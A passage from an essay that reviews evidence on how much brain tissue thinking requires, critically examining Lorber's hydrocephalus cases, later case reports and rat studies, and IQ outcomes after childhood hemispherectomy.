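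Both are mistaken. *Discrepancy Between Cerebral Structure and Cognitive Functioning* (Nahm, Rousseau and Greyson, 2017) lists a one-page item from 1978, a chapter in a 1983 German conference volume, and *Brain and Ventricular Volume in Hydrocephalus* (Jackson and Lorber, 1984), a three-page paper in a journal of paediatric surgery. All three are obscure and none is a full account of the series, but they contain enough to check the famous version.

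| | Lewin's article, 1980 | Lorber's own publications, 1983 and 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients scanned | About 600 | 687 |
| Most severe group | Fluid fills 95% of the skull; nearly 60 people | Fluid appears to fill over 90% of the skull; 16 people |
| IQ in that group | Half above 100 | Half at 100 or more |
| Student's IQ | 126 | 130 overall, 140 verbal |
| Student's brain | "50 or 150 g" | 56% of normal volume |
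| Why he saw a doctor | Slightly large head | Problems with hormonal development |

The severe group shrank from nearly 60 people to 16, even though the later definition is looser and should have included more people. The later count leaves eight people, not 30, with extreme hydrocephalus and an IQ of at least 100, which would still be remarkable.

The figures for the student's brain differ even more. An ordinary adult's cerebellum weighs about 154 grams, so a whole brain of 50 to 150 grams would leave nothing for the hemispheres. Lorber must have been guessing or referring only to the hemispheres. His published numbers are also inconsistent. If the student had 56% of a normal brain, he had about 800 cubic centimetres of tissue. For fluid to fill more than 90% of his skull, the skull would have had to hold about eight litres, more than five times the usual amount. The 90% most likely describes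 how the scans looked. A slice through the middle of swollen ventricles is nearly all fluid, while slices above and below it contain much more tissue.

Lorber knew about part of this problem. According to Nahm and colleagues, he stressed that his patients usually had enlarged heads, and that a thin layer of tissue around a large head adds up to more brain than it seems to. He estimated brain volume at 61% of normal for a five-year-old girl with an IQ of 123, and at 70–90% for six people with less extreme hydrocephalus. But Jackson and Lorber cautioned that their measurements included deep structures, so the hemispheres had probably lost more than the totals suggest.

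Two other publications describe less favorable outcomes. In 1965 Lorber described a boy with apparent hydranencephaly and normal development. The boy turned out to have extreme hydrocephalus, and his right hemisphere re-expanded fully after a shunt. He had no paralysis, but he later scored 66 on an IQ test. In 1992 Berker, Lorber and colleagues described three children with large ventricles and verbal IQs of 77, 82 and 92.

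The mathematics student does seem to have been real and very able. His score may be several points too high if the testers used old norms, but that makes little difference at 130. He was less healthy than the legend suggests. He had sought help at 20 for the hormonal problem, and he began having occasional major seizures at 23. In *Ninety percent of your brain is (not) useless*, the anthropologist John Hawks found it incredible that a doctor would order a brain scan because a student wore a large hat, and correctly guessed that something else had prompted the referral.

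### How fluid thins a brain without emptying it

An infant's skull bones have not yet fused, so the head can grow as fluid builds up in the ventricles and the brain stretches around them. White matter is damaged most because it lies next to the ventricles. Stretching and compression damage the connecting fibres, slow the blood supply and kill some cells, as *Reduction of astrogliosis and microgliosis by cerebrospinal fluid shunting in experimental hydrocephalus* explains. The fibres also lose myelin, the fatty insulation that lets them carry signals quickly, according to *Acquired hydrocephalus is associated with neuroinflammation, progenitor loss, and cellular changes*.

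The cell bodies of neurons in the cortex, on the far side of the white matter from the ventricles, can survive while the cortex flattens and its folds open out. When pressure builds slowly, fibres also have time to lengthen and connections have time to adjust, unlike in a stroke.

If the neurons are still there, relieving the pressure early should restore much of the brain's shape, and it often does. Lorber followed 54 infants whose hemispheres were at most 10 millimetres thick. After a shunt, 21 of them had no hydrocephalus on later scans. One boy with 3 millimetres of tissue at seven weeks had an IQ of 135 at the age of ten. He seems unlikely to have regrown most of a cortex. Experiments on cats, which Lewin described and Hawks quotes, support this. Stretched fibres shorten again when the pressure falls, and scar tissue fills some of the gaps, but lost nerve cells do not return.

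The scanners of the 1970s could not distinguish a stretched cortex from a missing one. Hawks puts their resolution limit at about a millimetre, so "a millimeter or so" means only that the layer was almost too thin to measure. Each point in the image averaged everything within a slice that was commonly around a centimetre thick, so a thin layer of brain lying against bone blurred into it. Hawks also says he had never seen a hydrocephalus scan in which the tissue was equally thin all the way round.

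His next argument is weaker. Hawks points out that normal cortex is only about 2 millimetres thick, and Branwen takes this to mean that a 1-millimetre layer is not so far from normal. But most of the surface of normal cortex is hidden in folds. If its roughly 600 grams of grey matter were spread smoothly inside a skull of ordinary size, they would form a layer about a centimetre thick. A smooth 1-millimetre layer would contain only a tenth as much. So if the student's brain really had been a millimetre thick everywhere, he would have lost most of his cortex, and the sceptics' case therefore depends on the measurement being wrong.

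It was probably wrong, given the estimate of 56%. If the cerebellum and the deep structures were intact, that figure leaves about half the normal mass for the hemispheres, or roughly 600 grams, which is about what the cortex alone normally weighs. The student could have had a nearly complete cortex with hardly any white matter, half of each, or any mixture in between. These possibilities differ by billions of neurons but can't be told apart by volume.

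### The French civil servant

The case that revived Lorber's claims appeared in *The Lancet* in 2007. A 44-year-old man went to a hospital in Marseille because his left leg had been weak for two weeks. According to CBS News, doctors had put in a shunt when he was six months old to treat hydrocephalus, and had revised it when he was 14, after he had trouble with his legs and balance. His medical history was otherwise normal. He was married with two children and worked as a civil servant.

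*Brain of a white-collar worker* (Feuillet, Dufour and Pelletier, 2007) describes a man with leg weakness whose scans showed enormous ventricles surrounded by a thin sheet of tissue. His doctors treated the weakness with a new shunt. His IQ was 75, with a verbal score of 84 and a performance score of 70. About one person in twenty scores below 75. Nahm and colleagues give his overall IQ as 70, apparently by mistake.

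The press turned this into a story about a man missing most of his brain and living an entirely normal life. A contributor to *Is this for real?* (2016), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, objected that he was neither missing his brain nor normal. The second objection is a little harsh, since many people with an IQ of 75 hold jobs and raise families. But his score was well below average, and nobody knows what it would have been without the disease.

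Feuillet told New Scientist's *Man with tiny brain shocks doctors* that it was hard to give an exact percentage for the reduction in the man's brain volume because the team had not measured it with software. Judging by eye, he thought the reduction was more than 50% to 75%. A commenter on NeuroLogica Blog later wrote that the man had "only 10% of his brain by mass", but the *Lancet* report has no such figure. Structures such as the thalamus were not in their usual places on the scans, but Nahm and colleagues think the fluid had most likely pushed them towards the skull.

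### A retracted case and some better ones

In 2012, de Oliveira and other Brazilian neurosurgeons published what looked like another case. They showed the scan of a supposedly symptom-free adult with huge ventricles beside a nearly identical scan of a severely disabled one. The journal withdrew the article four years later. *Retraction* (2016) states that the images had not come from the surgeons' laboratories and that the surgeons had not credited the source. The healthy patient seems to have been the Marseille civil servant, whom several writers had by then counted twice, as two independent confirmations of Lorber.

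Other adult cases do not depend on that article. The neurologist Joseph Masdeu and colleagues described a 44-year-old woman with very large ventricles and an IQ of 98, who worked as an administrator in a government agency and spoke seven languages. Her case is much better evidence than the Marseille man's, because her score was average and a published study examined how her brain drained its fluid. Doctors in Leipzig found an "incredibly large" hydrocephalus in a man who came in with a headache. He had led an unremarkable life, but the magazine account of his case includes no test scores.

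Gazzaniga and Queenan mention three more cases in *Is your brain really necessary for consciousness?* A woman of 60, reported in 2013, had been employed until recently, was married with a child and could live alone. A man of 60, reported in 2018, was unmarried and out of work but played in a band and sang in a choir. A person of 72, reported in 2021, lived independently. Gazzaniga and Queenan conclude that people can manage with far less cortex than anyone thought. The scans don't establish this, because a thin layer of cortex over a large cavity may still contain most of the usual amount of cortex.

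Nahm and colleagues also cite an 1823 report of a boy who was bedridden but mentally alert until he died at ten. The autopsy reportedly found "no trace of a brain" in his skull. A child with no brainstem cannot breathe, so this finding cannot describe the boy's brain as it was when he was alive. The case is of historical interest, but it is not evidence of how much brain intelligence requires.

### Rats with the same condition

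Researchers did measure the volume of the cortex in one rat. In *Life without a brain*, Ferris, Cai and colleagues (2019) describe R222, a rat they found while scanning a group of two-year-olds (old for the species). Its brain, including the fluid, was about twice the usual size. The cortex at the back had thinned to a narrow strip, and they could not see the hippocampus on the scan. When they stained the tissue after the rat died, they found the hippocampus compressed and displaced.

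However, the total volume of R222's cortex was only 7% below that of other rats of the same age. The cortex had stretched over a larger area, and its front part was intact. R222 therefore cannot show what a rat does without a cortex. The title of the article is badly misleading, and so is its suggestion that R222 relied on an older system centred on the brainstem.

R222 balanced on a beam, stayed on a rotating rod and found the escape hole in a maze about as well as its peers. In another test, the researchers put unfamiliar objects in a box with each rat. Normal rats investigate such objects, but R222 huddled in a corner and approached none of them. Ferris and colleagues suspect anxiety or a loss of goal-directed behaviour. They could easily have missed this abnormal behaviour if they had tested only movement and the maze.

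*Memory deficits in Sprague Dawley rats with spontaneous ventriculomegaly* (2020) reports something similar in laboratory rats. The animals all looked and moved normally, but those with enlarged ventricles made worse decisions in memory tests. People whom a case report calls normal because they have a job and are married may also have deficits of this kind. The neuropsychologist Rex Jung predicted in a comment on Neuroskeptic's post that detailed testing of these patients would find some.

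A hydrocephalic brain may also have less spare capacity. *Sleep Disturbance and Severe Hydrocephalus in a Normally Behaving Wistar Rat* (2023) describes a rat that scored 5.3 out of 6 at walking along a beam. The researchers then gave it and other rats an experimental head injury. The injury caused only a tiny lesion in its cortex, but its score fell to zero, while the other rats lost two points on average. One rat is weak evidence, but this result is what one would expect if the thinned brain had already been using all its spare capacity to reach a normal score.

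### How most patients fare

These patients are exceptional compared with others who have hydrocephalus. *Adult outcome of pediatric hydrocephalus* (2012) reports that before shunts came into wide use in the 1960s, only about 20% of affected children reached adulthood, and most of those who did had severe disabilities. It also notes that many follow-up studies relied on surveys, so the patients who replied may not be typical.

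Lindquist, Fernell and colleagues (2014) avoided part of this problem in *Quality of life in adults treated in infancy for hydrocephalus* by starting from a population-based series. The 29 adults they studied rated their quality of life about as highly as controls did. However, the study included only people without an intellectual disability who agreed to take part.

In *The long-term outcome of children with VP shunt and hydrocephalus* (2025), the families of 30 children answered a questionnaire. Eleven were developing normally for their age, five had learning disabilities and 14 had delayed development or a cognitive impairment. Outcomes are no better when doctors detect severe hydrocephalus before birth. *Ethical Dilemmas in Postnatal Treatment of Severe Congenital Hydrocephalus* cites an Irish series of 17 such pregnancies. Seven babies died, and five of the ten survivors had severe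 developmental delay, cerebral palsy or both.

Against this background, Lorber's statement that half of his most severe group had IQs above 100 looks odd, but Hawks and Branwen overstate the problem. Hawks calls it mathematically implausible because only half of healthy people score above 100, and Branwen reads it as a claim that the disease raises intelligence. If half the group scored above 100, its median was normal, and with only 16 patients the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters. Selection is a better objection, because Lorber looked for surprising patients and retested only the adults who agreed to it, which Hawks compares to studying car crashes by interviewing the people who walked away.

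The size of the ventricles is a poor guide to intelligence. In a 1981 study that Nahm and colleagues cite, the thickness of the cortex before a shunt did not predict how intelligent the children became. The cause of the hydrocephalus seems to matter more, because bleeding destroys brain tissue while a simple blockage mostly displaces it. In *Post-haemorrhagic hydrocephalus is associated with poorer surgical and neurodevelopmental sequelae* (2021), 63% of children whose hydrocephalus followed a brain haemorrhage had cerebral palsy, while only 13% of those with spina bifida and related defects went to special schools.

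Leaving enlarged ventricles untreated can be harmless. *Asymptomatic ventriculomegaly in myelomeningocele* (2025) compared patients with spina bifida from hospitals that differed in how readily they put in shunts. Patients from the hospital that was slower to use shunts did as well or better on every test, including reading and arithmetic. Shunts can fail or become infected, which may explain part of the gap, and other differences between the hospitals may explain the rest.

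### Claims that memory or mind lies outside the brain

A few writers, most explicitly the biochemist Donald Forsdyke, think that these cases undermine neuroscience itself. In *Long-term memory* (2014), Forsdyke argues that if people with 5% of the usual brain tissue have normal memories, then the amount of information in a brain does not depend on its size. Neuroscientists reply that the brain has spare capacity, or that surviving tissue takes over. Forsdyke answers that these explanations must fail at some point as the brain shrinks, and that 5% is surely past that point.

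Forsdyke (2015), in *Wittgenstein's Certainty is Uncertain*, sets out three possibilities for how memories are stored. The brain may store them in a chemical or physical form that fits current knowledge, or in an unknown subatomic form. Or they may be stored outside the body, with the brain reading and writing them like a terminal in cloud computing. He admits that the evidence for storage outside the body is far from sufficient, and in 2014 he said he would still bet on storage within the brain.

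Forsdyke is right that if anyone reasoned normally with 5% of the usual number of neurons, the standard account would face a serious problem. But the 5% comes from subtracting Lewin's 95% from 100%, and Lorber's own estimate for his most famous patient was eleven times as high. One of the two cases Forsdyke offers as independent confirmation comes from the retracted article, and the other is a man with an IQ of 75. He also acknowledges that nobody had tested the long-term memory of Lorber's patients.

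Storing information outside the brain would not solve the puzzle even if the 5% figure were right. A receiver missing 95% of its parts should also work badly, and the theory doesn't explain why this one would still work. Nor does it explain why most people with such scans are impaired, or why Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories after surgeons removed a small piece of each temporal lobe. Nobody has ever detected a signal passing between the brain and an outside store.

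Nahm and colleagues are more careful, and accept that most neurons may survive in severe hydrocephalus. Two of the three work at the University of Virginia's Division of Perceptual Studies, which investigates near-death experiences and children's reports of past lives, and the Society for Psychical Research paid for the review. Their main question is how brain tissue can reorganise itself, such as how other neurons "know" to take over when the part that handles language is missing, without some higher controller to direct them. They raise the possibility that the mind itself takes part.

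Neurons can reorganize without a controller directing them. A child hears speech all day, the signals reach whatever tissue is still connected, and connections that help the child understand and respond grow stronger. Similarly, a blind person's visual cortex can start processing Braille without anything directing the change. The details of this process are far from settled, and Nahm and colleagues are right that researchers have studied these patients too little, but the missing details are not evidence for a controller.

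In a recent preprint, *Robustness of the Mind-Body Interface*, Karina Kofman and Michael Levin collect cases that fit poorly with the usual view of brain and mind, hoping that these anomalies will lead to progress. Mind Matters (2025) presents the preprint as part of the scientific case that people have immortal souls, which no brain scan could establish.

The sceptics' arguments also vary in quality. Neuroskeptic interpreted Forsdyke's illustration as showing a mostly intact shell of grey matter with much of the white matter gone, which would make these cases a puzzle about how much white matter a brain needs. This interpretation is probably right, and it fits what is known about the disease. But the illustration came from the article that the journal later withdrew, and judging tissue by eye from a small picture is risky even when the patient's identity is certain.

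Branwen argues that brain tissue uses so much energy that, if 5% of it were enough, natural selection should have removed the rest long ago. Branwen also asks why, if hydrocephalus could boost intelligence, it isn't common among eminent scientists. Both arguments work well against the extreme claim but are weak against the more modest idea that a person could lose a third or half of the hemispheres' volume and still think well, because a reserve that protects against injury and disease might be worth the energy it uses. Branwen accepts something close to this, and attributes the patients' resilience to plasticity and to the kind of surplus capacity found in oversized artificial networks.

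### What one case can settle

Masdeu's patient had average intelligence, held a skilled job and knew seven languages, even though the ventricles had pushed the brain far out of its normal shape. One well-documented case like this is enough to show that thought does not depend on the standard layout of the hemispheres.

More case reports like these would not show how often people with hydrocephalus do this well. Journals publish the surprising cases, which makes good outcomes look more common than they are. But doctors found several of these people by accident, when they came in with a headache or a weak leg, and others like them presumably never have a scan, which has the opposite effect. Nobody knows how far the two biases cancel out. Finding out would require scanning a large sample of the general population and testing everyone with enlarged ventricles.

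The cases also don't show how much tissue a person can lose. Modern MRI could measure the volumes of grey and white matter separately, and Neuroskeptic was surprised that so few researchers had tried. Counting neurons would require a brain donated after death, and in 2015 neither Neuroskeptic nor Forsdyke could find a published post-mortem study of brain tissue from anyone in this group. The best figure for the mathematics student is still an estimate from early CT scans that he had 56% of a normal brain, and we can't tell how much of the missing 44% was cortex and how much was white matter.

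## Surgical series on people with one working hemisphere

There is little doubt about how much cortex is missing after a hemispherectomy, unlike in hydrocephalus, because the surgeon chose what to cut and can check the result on a scan. Hospitals have also tested many of these patients before and after the operation. But surgeons only operate on people whose brains are already badly diseased, so the effects of losing a hemisphere are hard to separate from those of the disease.

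### What surgeons cut and what they leave

The operation is meant to stop epilepsy that starts in one hemisphere and does not respond to drugs. The seizures may come several times a day and can spread to the healthier hemisphere and disrupt it. Great Ormond Street Hospital's *Hemispherotomy*, a guide for families, describes the modern version, which disconnects the hemisphere but leaves it in the head.

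Del Gaudio, Ferrao Santos and Raftopoulos (2023), in *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy*, trace hemispherotomy back to Walter Dandy, who removed a whole hemisphere except for the basal ganglia to treat brain tumours. When surgeons later used Dandy's operation for epilepsy, it stopped or nearly stopped the seizures in 85% of patients. But about 35% got worse in the long run, and autopsies found iron deposits from old bleeding on the surface of the brain. To avoid this, Theodore Rasmussen removed only part of the hemisphere and disconnected the rest. Surgeons now remove even less. In Del Gaudio and colleagues' version, the surgeon works through a hole in the cortex no larger than 20 by 10 millimetres, cutting the corpus callosum and the fibres that join the hemisphere to deeper structures.

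To spare the basal ganglia, thalamus and brainstem, Del Gaudio and colleagues cut on the outer side of the basal ganglia's largest part. By contrast, Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2021) note in *Reorganization of the Social Brain* that complete removal of a hemisphere often includes the deep structures on that side.

"Half a brain" is a loose description, since the patient keeps the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons. But each side of the cerebellum works mainly with the cortex on the opposite side, so one side has lost the cortex it mainly worked with and is less useful than before.

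### Scores before and after the operation

The most informative IQ figures come from *The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children* (Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues, 2004). Seventy-nine children had a hemispherectomy at Johns Hopkins Hospital between 1968 and 1997. By the follow-up, four had died, two had moved and could not be reached, and two had declined to take part, which left 71. In nearly all of them, surgeons had removed the cortex of one hemisphere rather than the whole hemisphere. The children were seven years old on average at the operation and took the follow-up tests about five years later.

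The children had one of three kinds of disease. Rasmussen encephalitis is an inflammation of unknown cause that gradually destroys the cortex of one hemisphere, usually in a previously healthy child. Cortical dysplasia is a malformation of the cortex that arises before birth. The third kind was vascular disease, either a stroke around the time of birth or malformed blood vessels.

| Cause of the seizures | Children at follow-up | Mean IQ at follow-up | Children tested before and after | Mean IQ before | Mean IQ after |
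|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen encephalitis | 37 | 72.8 | 31 | 80.5 | 75.7 |
| Vascular | 7 | 78.3 | 7 | 72.7 | 78.3 |
| Cortical dysplasia | 27 | 37.0 | 15 | 40.6 | 40.1 |

Some of the lowest scores are developmental quotients rather than IQs. Psychologists sometimes used these when a child could not manage an ordinary test. The quotient is the age the child functions at, divided by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who functions like a four-year-old scores 40.

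IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of the 53 children tested both before and after surgery. It fell by more than that in 11 and rose by more than that in eight. The average for all 53 went from about 68 to 66. A change of less than 15 points isn't necessarily small, since a child could lose 14, almost a full standard deviation. The follow-up scores for children aged six to 16 are also probably six or seven points too high, because the team compared their results from 1996–1998 with the norms of a test published in 1974.

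Even so, the average loss was only two points after an operation that disables half of the cortex. In these children, that half may have been doing almost nothing before surgery, but the result is weak evidence about healthy people.

### Tissue that was already failing

Most of these patients had lost much of the affected hemisphere's function before surgery. All 25 people in Del Gaudio and colleagues' series already had weakness or paralysis on one side, with no useful movement in that hand, and all had at least a moderate developmental delay. *Cognitive performance in distinct groups of children undergoing epilepsy surgery* reports that children with epilepsy affecting a whole hemisphere scored lower before surgery than children whose epilepsy came from a smaller area.

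Devlin, Cross and colleagues (2003), in *Clinical outcomes of hemispherectomy for epilepsy in childhood and adolescence*, followed 33 children treated at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. Weakness on one side of the body stayed the same in 22, got worse in six and improved in five. Cutting off healthy motor cortex should paralyse the opposite side of the body, and should not improve its movement. None of the 33 lost language or declined significantly in cognitive ability, and four improved. Behaviour also improved in 92% of those who had had behavioural problems. The most likely explanation is that the diseased hemisphere had been interfering with the other one.

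The diseased hemisphere still had some useful functions before surgery, however. Millichap (2003), summarizing the same study in *Outcome of Hemispherectomy for Epilepsy*, adds that 13 children lost part of their visual field and that fine finger movements got worse in five. In the Hopkins series, children with Rasmussen encephalitis dropped about seven points on a picture-naming test.

Rasmussen encephalitis gives the best idea of how much ability is lost to disease before surgery, because most of the children start out healthy. Their mean IQ just before the operation was 80.5, after about three years of seizures. If their mean was 100 before they became ill, they lost about 20 points to the disease and its treatment, and another five to the operation. Nobody tested them when they were healthy, so the 20 is a guess, but it seems unlikely that the operation caused most of the loss.

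Children with Rasmussen encephalitis who had lost the left hemisphere scored an average of 65.6 at follow-up, and those who had lost the right averaged 78.3. Pulsifer and colleagues found a similar gap before surgery and concluded that the disease was the most likely cause of this difference too.

### Why the cause predicts the outcome

The condition of the one working hemisphere matters most to the patient. A stroke around birth often destroys tissue on one side only. Rasmussen encephalitis also affects one side, and it typically begins after several years of normal development. In the Hopkins series, the average age at the first seizure was six. Cortical dysplasia arises while the whole brain is forming, and whatever disturbed one hemisphere may have disturbed the other too subtly for a scan to show. Seizures began in the first year of life in 24 of the 27 Hopkins children with dysplasia,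 so those 24 never had a period of normal learning.

Seizures were also harder to stop in the dysplasia patients. At follow-up, all seven vascular patients were free of seizures, compared with 73% of the Rasmussen group and 44% of the dysplasia group. Devlin and colleagues reported a similar result in London, where only 31% of children with developmental malformations became seizure-free.

Among the dysplasia patients tested twice, those who still had seizures had a mean IQ of 29.3, against 49.5 for those who did not. Pulsifer and colleagues suggest that the low IQ and the persistent seizures were both signs of a more widespread brain problem. This fits the figures better than the idea that the continuing seizures lowered IQ, because the children who still had seizures had not lost more points since the operation than the others.

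Studies that looked directly at the remaining hemisphere support this. In *The spectrum of long-term cognitive and functional outcome after hemispherectomy in childhood*, van Schooneveld and Braun describe outcomes at least five years after surgery, ranging from profound disability to low-normal cognition and a reasonably independent life. They take abnormalities in the remaining hemisphere as a sign that the whole brain is affected. *Determinants of Functional Outcome after Pediatric Hemispherotomy* (Ramantani, Cserpan and colleagues, 2024) covers walking, grasping and speaking in 455 children, and also found that the cause of the epilepsy and the state of the remaining hemisphere were key.

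So a mean IQ of 37 after surgery for dysplasia should not count as a measure of what half a healthy cortex can do, because the children's remaining hemisphere was probably damaged.

### Larger and newer series

The largest recent study of intelligence also has the most discouraging results. Ramantani, Cserpan and colleagues (2025), in *Determinants of intellectual and developmental outcomes in a multicenter pediatric hemispherotomy cohort*, collected scores for 296 children who had a hemispherotomy between 2000 and 2016. Only 11% scored above 85, compared with about 84% of the general population. Another 16% scored from 70 to 84, and 22% from 55 to 69. The remaining 51% scored below 55, compared with roughly one in 700 people in the general population.

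These results came even though the surgery stopped seizures in 84% of the children. *Two-year outcomes following modified transsylvian peri-insular hemispherotomy* (2025) reports a higher rate, with all 32 patients free of seizures after two years. A child can still be severely disabled after surgery that succeeds in stopping seizures.

Children whose epilepsy began later did better, and those with a malformed cortex or abnormalities in the other hemisphere did worse. Children who stayed on epilepsy drugs after surgery had about half the odds of a better outcome, so Ramantani and colleagues stress stopping the drugs in good time. That advice may well be right, because the drugs can slow thinking. But doctors are also more likely to keep a child on drugs if the child is doing badly, and this kind of study can't separate the two explanations.

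*Hemispherotomy for Pediatric Post-Traumatic Epilepsy* (Akouri, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026) describes the operation in five boys whose epilepsy had a different cause, a severe head injury. All five became seizure-free. Three did well overall on tests and in their parents' reports, and two had both gains and new difficulties. Three of the boys also had some injury on the supposedly healthy side, so they had slightly less than one normal hemisphere working.

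IQ scores also don't measure how people manage as adults. Moosa and colleagues (2013) followed up 115 children after hemispherectomy. According to the Brain Recovery Project, a patient organisation, 83% could walk and 42% could read satisfactorily, but only 24% of those who had reached adulthood had paid work. Abnormalities in the unoperated hemisphere and the return of seizures were the main predictors of poor speech and reading. Cleveland Clinic's *Seizure freedom is the best single predictor of functional outcome* describes a related series of 170 children, two-thirds of whom were free of seizures at a median follow-up of 5.3 years.

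The employment figure is a poor measure of intelligence. Many of these adults have one useful hand and see only half the normal visual field, and those problems alone rule out a lot of jobs.

### The best results

At least one person who lost a hemisphere has tested above average, although people sometimes say nobody has. *Development of above normal language and intelligence 21 years after left hemispherectomy* (Smith and Sugar, 1975) describes a patient who lost the hemisphere that normally handles language and went on to finish college.

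The Hopkins series appears to contain another such case. Only two of its vascular patients had lost the left hemisphere. Pulsifer and colleagues give their mean IQ as 93.5 with a standard deviation of 20.5, so the two scores must be 79 and 108. The same arithmetic puts their ages at surgery at about 11 and 18, so the patient who scored 108 kept the left hemisphere until at least the age of 11. It had probably been working badly for years, and language may have moved to the right side long before the operation. Correcting for the outdated norms might lower the score by five to seven points, to just over 100.

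Good results after right hemispherectomy are less surprising, because most people's language depends on the left hemisphere. Bowren, Tranel and Boes (2021) describe an adult whose cognition was well preserved after losing the right hemisphere. Kliemann and colleagues tested three more adults, whose mean IQ was 93.7. They averaged 100 on verbal tasks and 84 on visual and spatial tasks. One of the four people in that study did not have surgery until age 20. Del Gaudio and colleagues report on two patients who had right-sided operations at about seven and nine and who have finished university and hold driving licences.

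These cases show that a person can have an above-average IQ with half of the usual cortex, and several more patients have at least average language ability. The evidence from the hydrocephalus cases is weaker.

Still, someone who scores 108 with one hemisphere might have scored 125 with two.

### Crowding

Crowding should be easiest to see in people who lost the left hemisphere early and had to learn to speak with the right.

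Bisten, Grün and colleagues (2025), in *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect*, looked for crowding in 22 people aged 12 to 43 who had had a hemispherotomy, typically about ten years earlier. They counted a person as showing crowding if verbal IQ was at least 10 points higher than performance IQ.

| Group | Verbal IQ (range) | Performance IQ (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding | 85.5 (69–110) | 64.5 (54–91) |
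| No crowding | 71.5 (51–89) | 73.5 (45–100) |

The paper describes its main figures as means in the text and medians in the table, but the pattern is clear either way. The crowding group scored 14 points higher than the other group on verbal tasks and nine points lower on the rest. Averaging each group's two scores gives 75 for the crowding group and 72.5 for the other. One possible interpretation is that a single hemisphere has a fixed capacity, which some people use mostly for language and others divide evenly.

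The numbers don't support that conclusion. Bisten and colleagues sorted people by the gap between their scores, so one group was bound to have a large gap. If the size of the gap is unrelated to overall ability, the two averages will be about equal whether or not there is a budget.

The definition also includes people it shouldn't. Some of those in the crowding group had lost the right hemisphere, not the left. Their language was presumably in its usual place, and they did badly on visual and spatial tasks because they had lost the tissue that normally handles them. Kliemann and colleagues' three right-sided patients have a gap of 17 points between their verbal and visual scores and would count as crowded under this definition, although crowding need not have caused the gap.

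The brain scan results are more interesting because they are reported separately for each hemisphere. The arcuate fasciculus is a bundle of fibres that links the main language areas, and the right hemisphere has a matching bundle. The team measured how strongly water in the bundle moves along the fibres instead of across them, which is a rough guide to how densely packed and well insulated the fibres are. Among people with only a right hemisphere, this measure was clearly higher in those with crowding than in those without. People with only a left hemisphere showed no such difference. This pattern would be expected if the right-hand bundle had taken on language, but only 12 people had left-sided surgery, and the team had no scans of them from before the operation.

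Crowding also appeared only in people whose disease was present from birth, which suggests that language has to move early. But only five participants had acquired their disease later. Among people with left-sided surgery, those with congenital disease had higher verbal scores than the rest. Their performance scores were lower, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

In the Hopkins data, children with Rasmussen encephalitis scored about 69 on a test of copying shapes whichever hemisphere they had lost. The right hemisphere is usually thought to be better at spatial tasks, so children who kept it should have scored much higher. Crowding would explain why they did not, but so would difficulty drawing, because losing the left hemisphere disables the right hand, which most people draw with.

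Decades of work on children with early left-sided brain damage suggest that crowding is real. If it is, a single hemisphere does not have a large unused reserve, because with one it could take on language without impairing other abilities. It is less clear what runs short. It might be neurons or connections, or it might be practice, since a child with one hemisphere who spends more effort learning to talk has less left for puzzles and drawing. If practice is what runs short, crowding does not show how much tissue the brain needs.

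### Words, faces and networks

Face and word recognition test the same idea more cleanly, because the tasks are simple and use similar materials. In most people, the right hemisphere is better at recognising faces and the left at written words. Granovetter and colleagues (2022) tested 40 people who had undergone hemispherectomy in childhood. They saw two faces or two words, one after the other, and judged whether the two were the same.

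Patients with one hemisphere averaged above 80% accuracy at both recognising faces and reading words. They were less accurate than people with two hemispheres, but those who had kept only the left hemisphere did about as well on each task as those who had kept only the right.

The researchers then made the comparison fairer by showing the images on only one side of the visual field, so that in people with two hemispheres the signal went first to just one. The patients still did somewhat worse. So either hemisphere can learn both tasks, but having to learn both seems to make it a little worse at each. Previous disease could also explain why the patients did worse, but it does not easily explain why it made no difference which hemisphere they had left.

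Brain scans suggest that the surviving hemisphere is organised fairly normally. In 2019, Kliemann and colleagues scanned six adults with one hemisphere while they rested, and compared them with healthy people. Areas whose activity normally rises and falls together still did so, and the usual networks, including those for vision, movement and attention, were all recognisable. Connections between networks were stronger than normal.

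Those stronger links might be how the remaining hemisphere compensates for the loss of the other, or they might equally mean that its networks are less distinct from each other, which would fit with crowding. Six people are too few to tell which explanation is right.

In the 2021 study, Kliemann and colleagues recorded two brain networks while four patients watched a cartoon. One network responds to other people's thoughts and feelings, and the other responds to their bodily states, such as pain. Both looked surprisingly typical, even in people who had lost the right hemisphere, which many researchers consider more important for social understanding. The patients made small talk and laughed at jokes, but all four reported some difficulties in daily life, such as having few friends or misreading non-verbal signals. The laboratory may have been too easy a setting to reveal these difficulties.

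### Who gets into a study

People who can lie still in a scanner for two hours are not typical of those who have had this operation. Bisten and colleagues enrolled 34 patients and had to exclude nine who could not complete the scans. Comparing studies makes the effect of such requirements clear.

| Study | People studied | IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Ramantani and colleagues (2025) | 296 children with a standardised score after surgery | 51% below 55, 11% above 85 |
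| Pulsifer and colleagues | 71 of 79 patients from one hospital | Mean 60 |
| Paul | 35 patients who could speak, without major malformations in the remaining hemisphere | Range 42–98, mean about 71 |
| Kliemann and colleagues (2021) | Three adults with right hemispherectomy who took part in a scanning study | Mean 94 |

The third row comes from *Global Neurocognitive Outcomes and Daily Living Skills after Pediatric Hemispherectomy* (Paul, 2026), a preliminary analysis that Paul presented in July. Paul excluded people with major surgical complications and children whose development was delayed before their seizures started. This makes the study more useful here, because it removes many of the patients whose remaining hemisphere was probably damaged too. The mean was still only about 71 (81 after right-sided surgery and 63 after left-sided surgery).

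Those figures are probably a better guide to the typical result with one reasonably healthy hemisphere than the means of 60 or 94, though they still include the effects of years of seizures and drugs. Paul, like Ramantani and colleagues, found that earlier seizures were associated with greater impairment.

Paul also asked patients and people who knew them to rate the patients' everyday skills. The patients rated themselves above average overall, but the others rated them as impaired, especially in practical matters such as looking after themselves, running a home and working. Overall results on a separate questionnaire about organisation and self-control were in the typical range, and Paul concludes that one hemisphere can support average everyday functioning of this kind. Because the patients rated their everyday skills higher than others did, their self-ratings alone are not enough to support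 that conclusion.

Selection also happens before surgery. Surgeons prefer patients whose disease is mostly on one side, so people with severe damage to both hemispheres rarely appear in these series. The series also leave out people with one damaged hemisphere and mild epilepsy, who don't need the operation, and some of them may think better than anyone who has had it.

### The missing comparison

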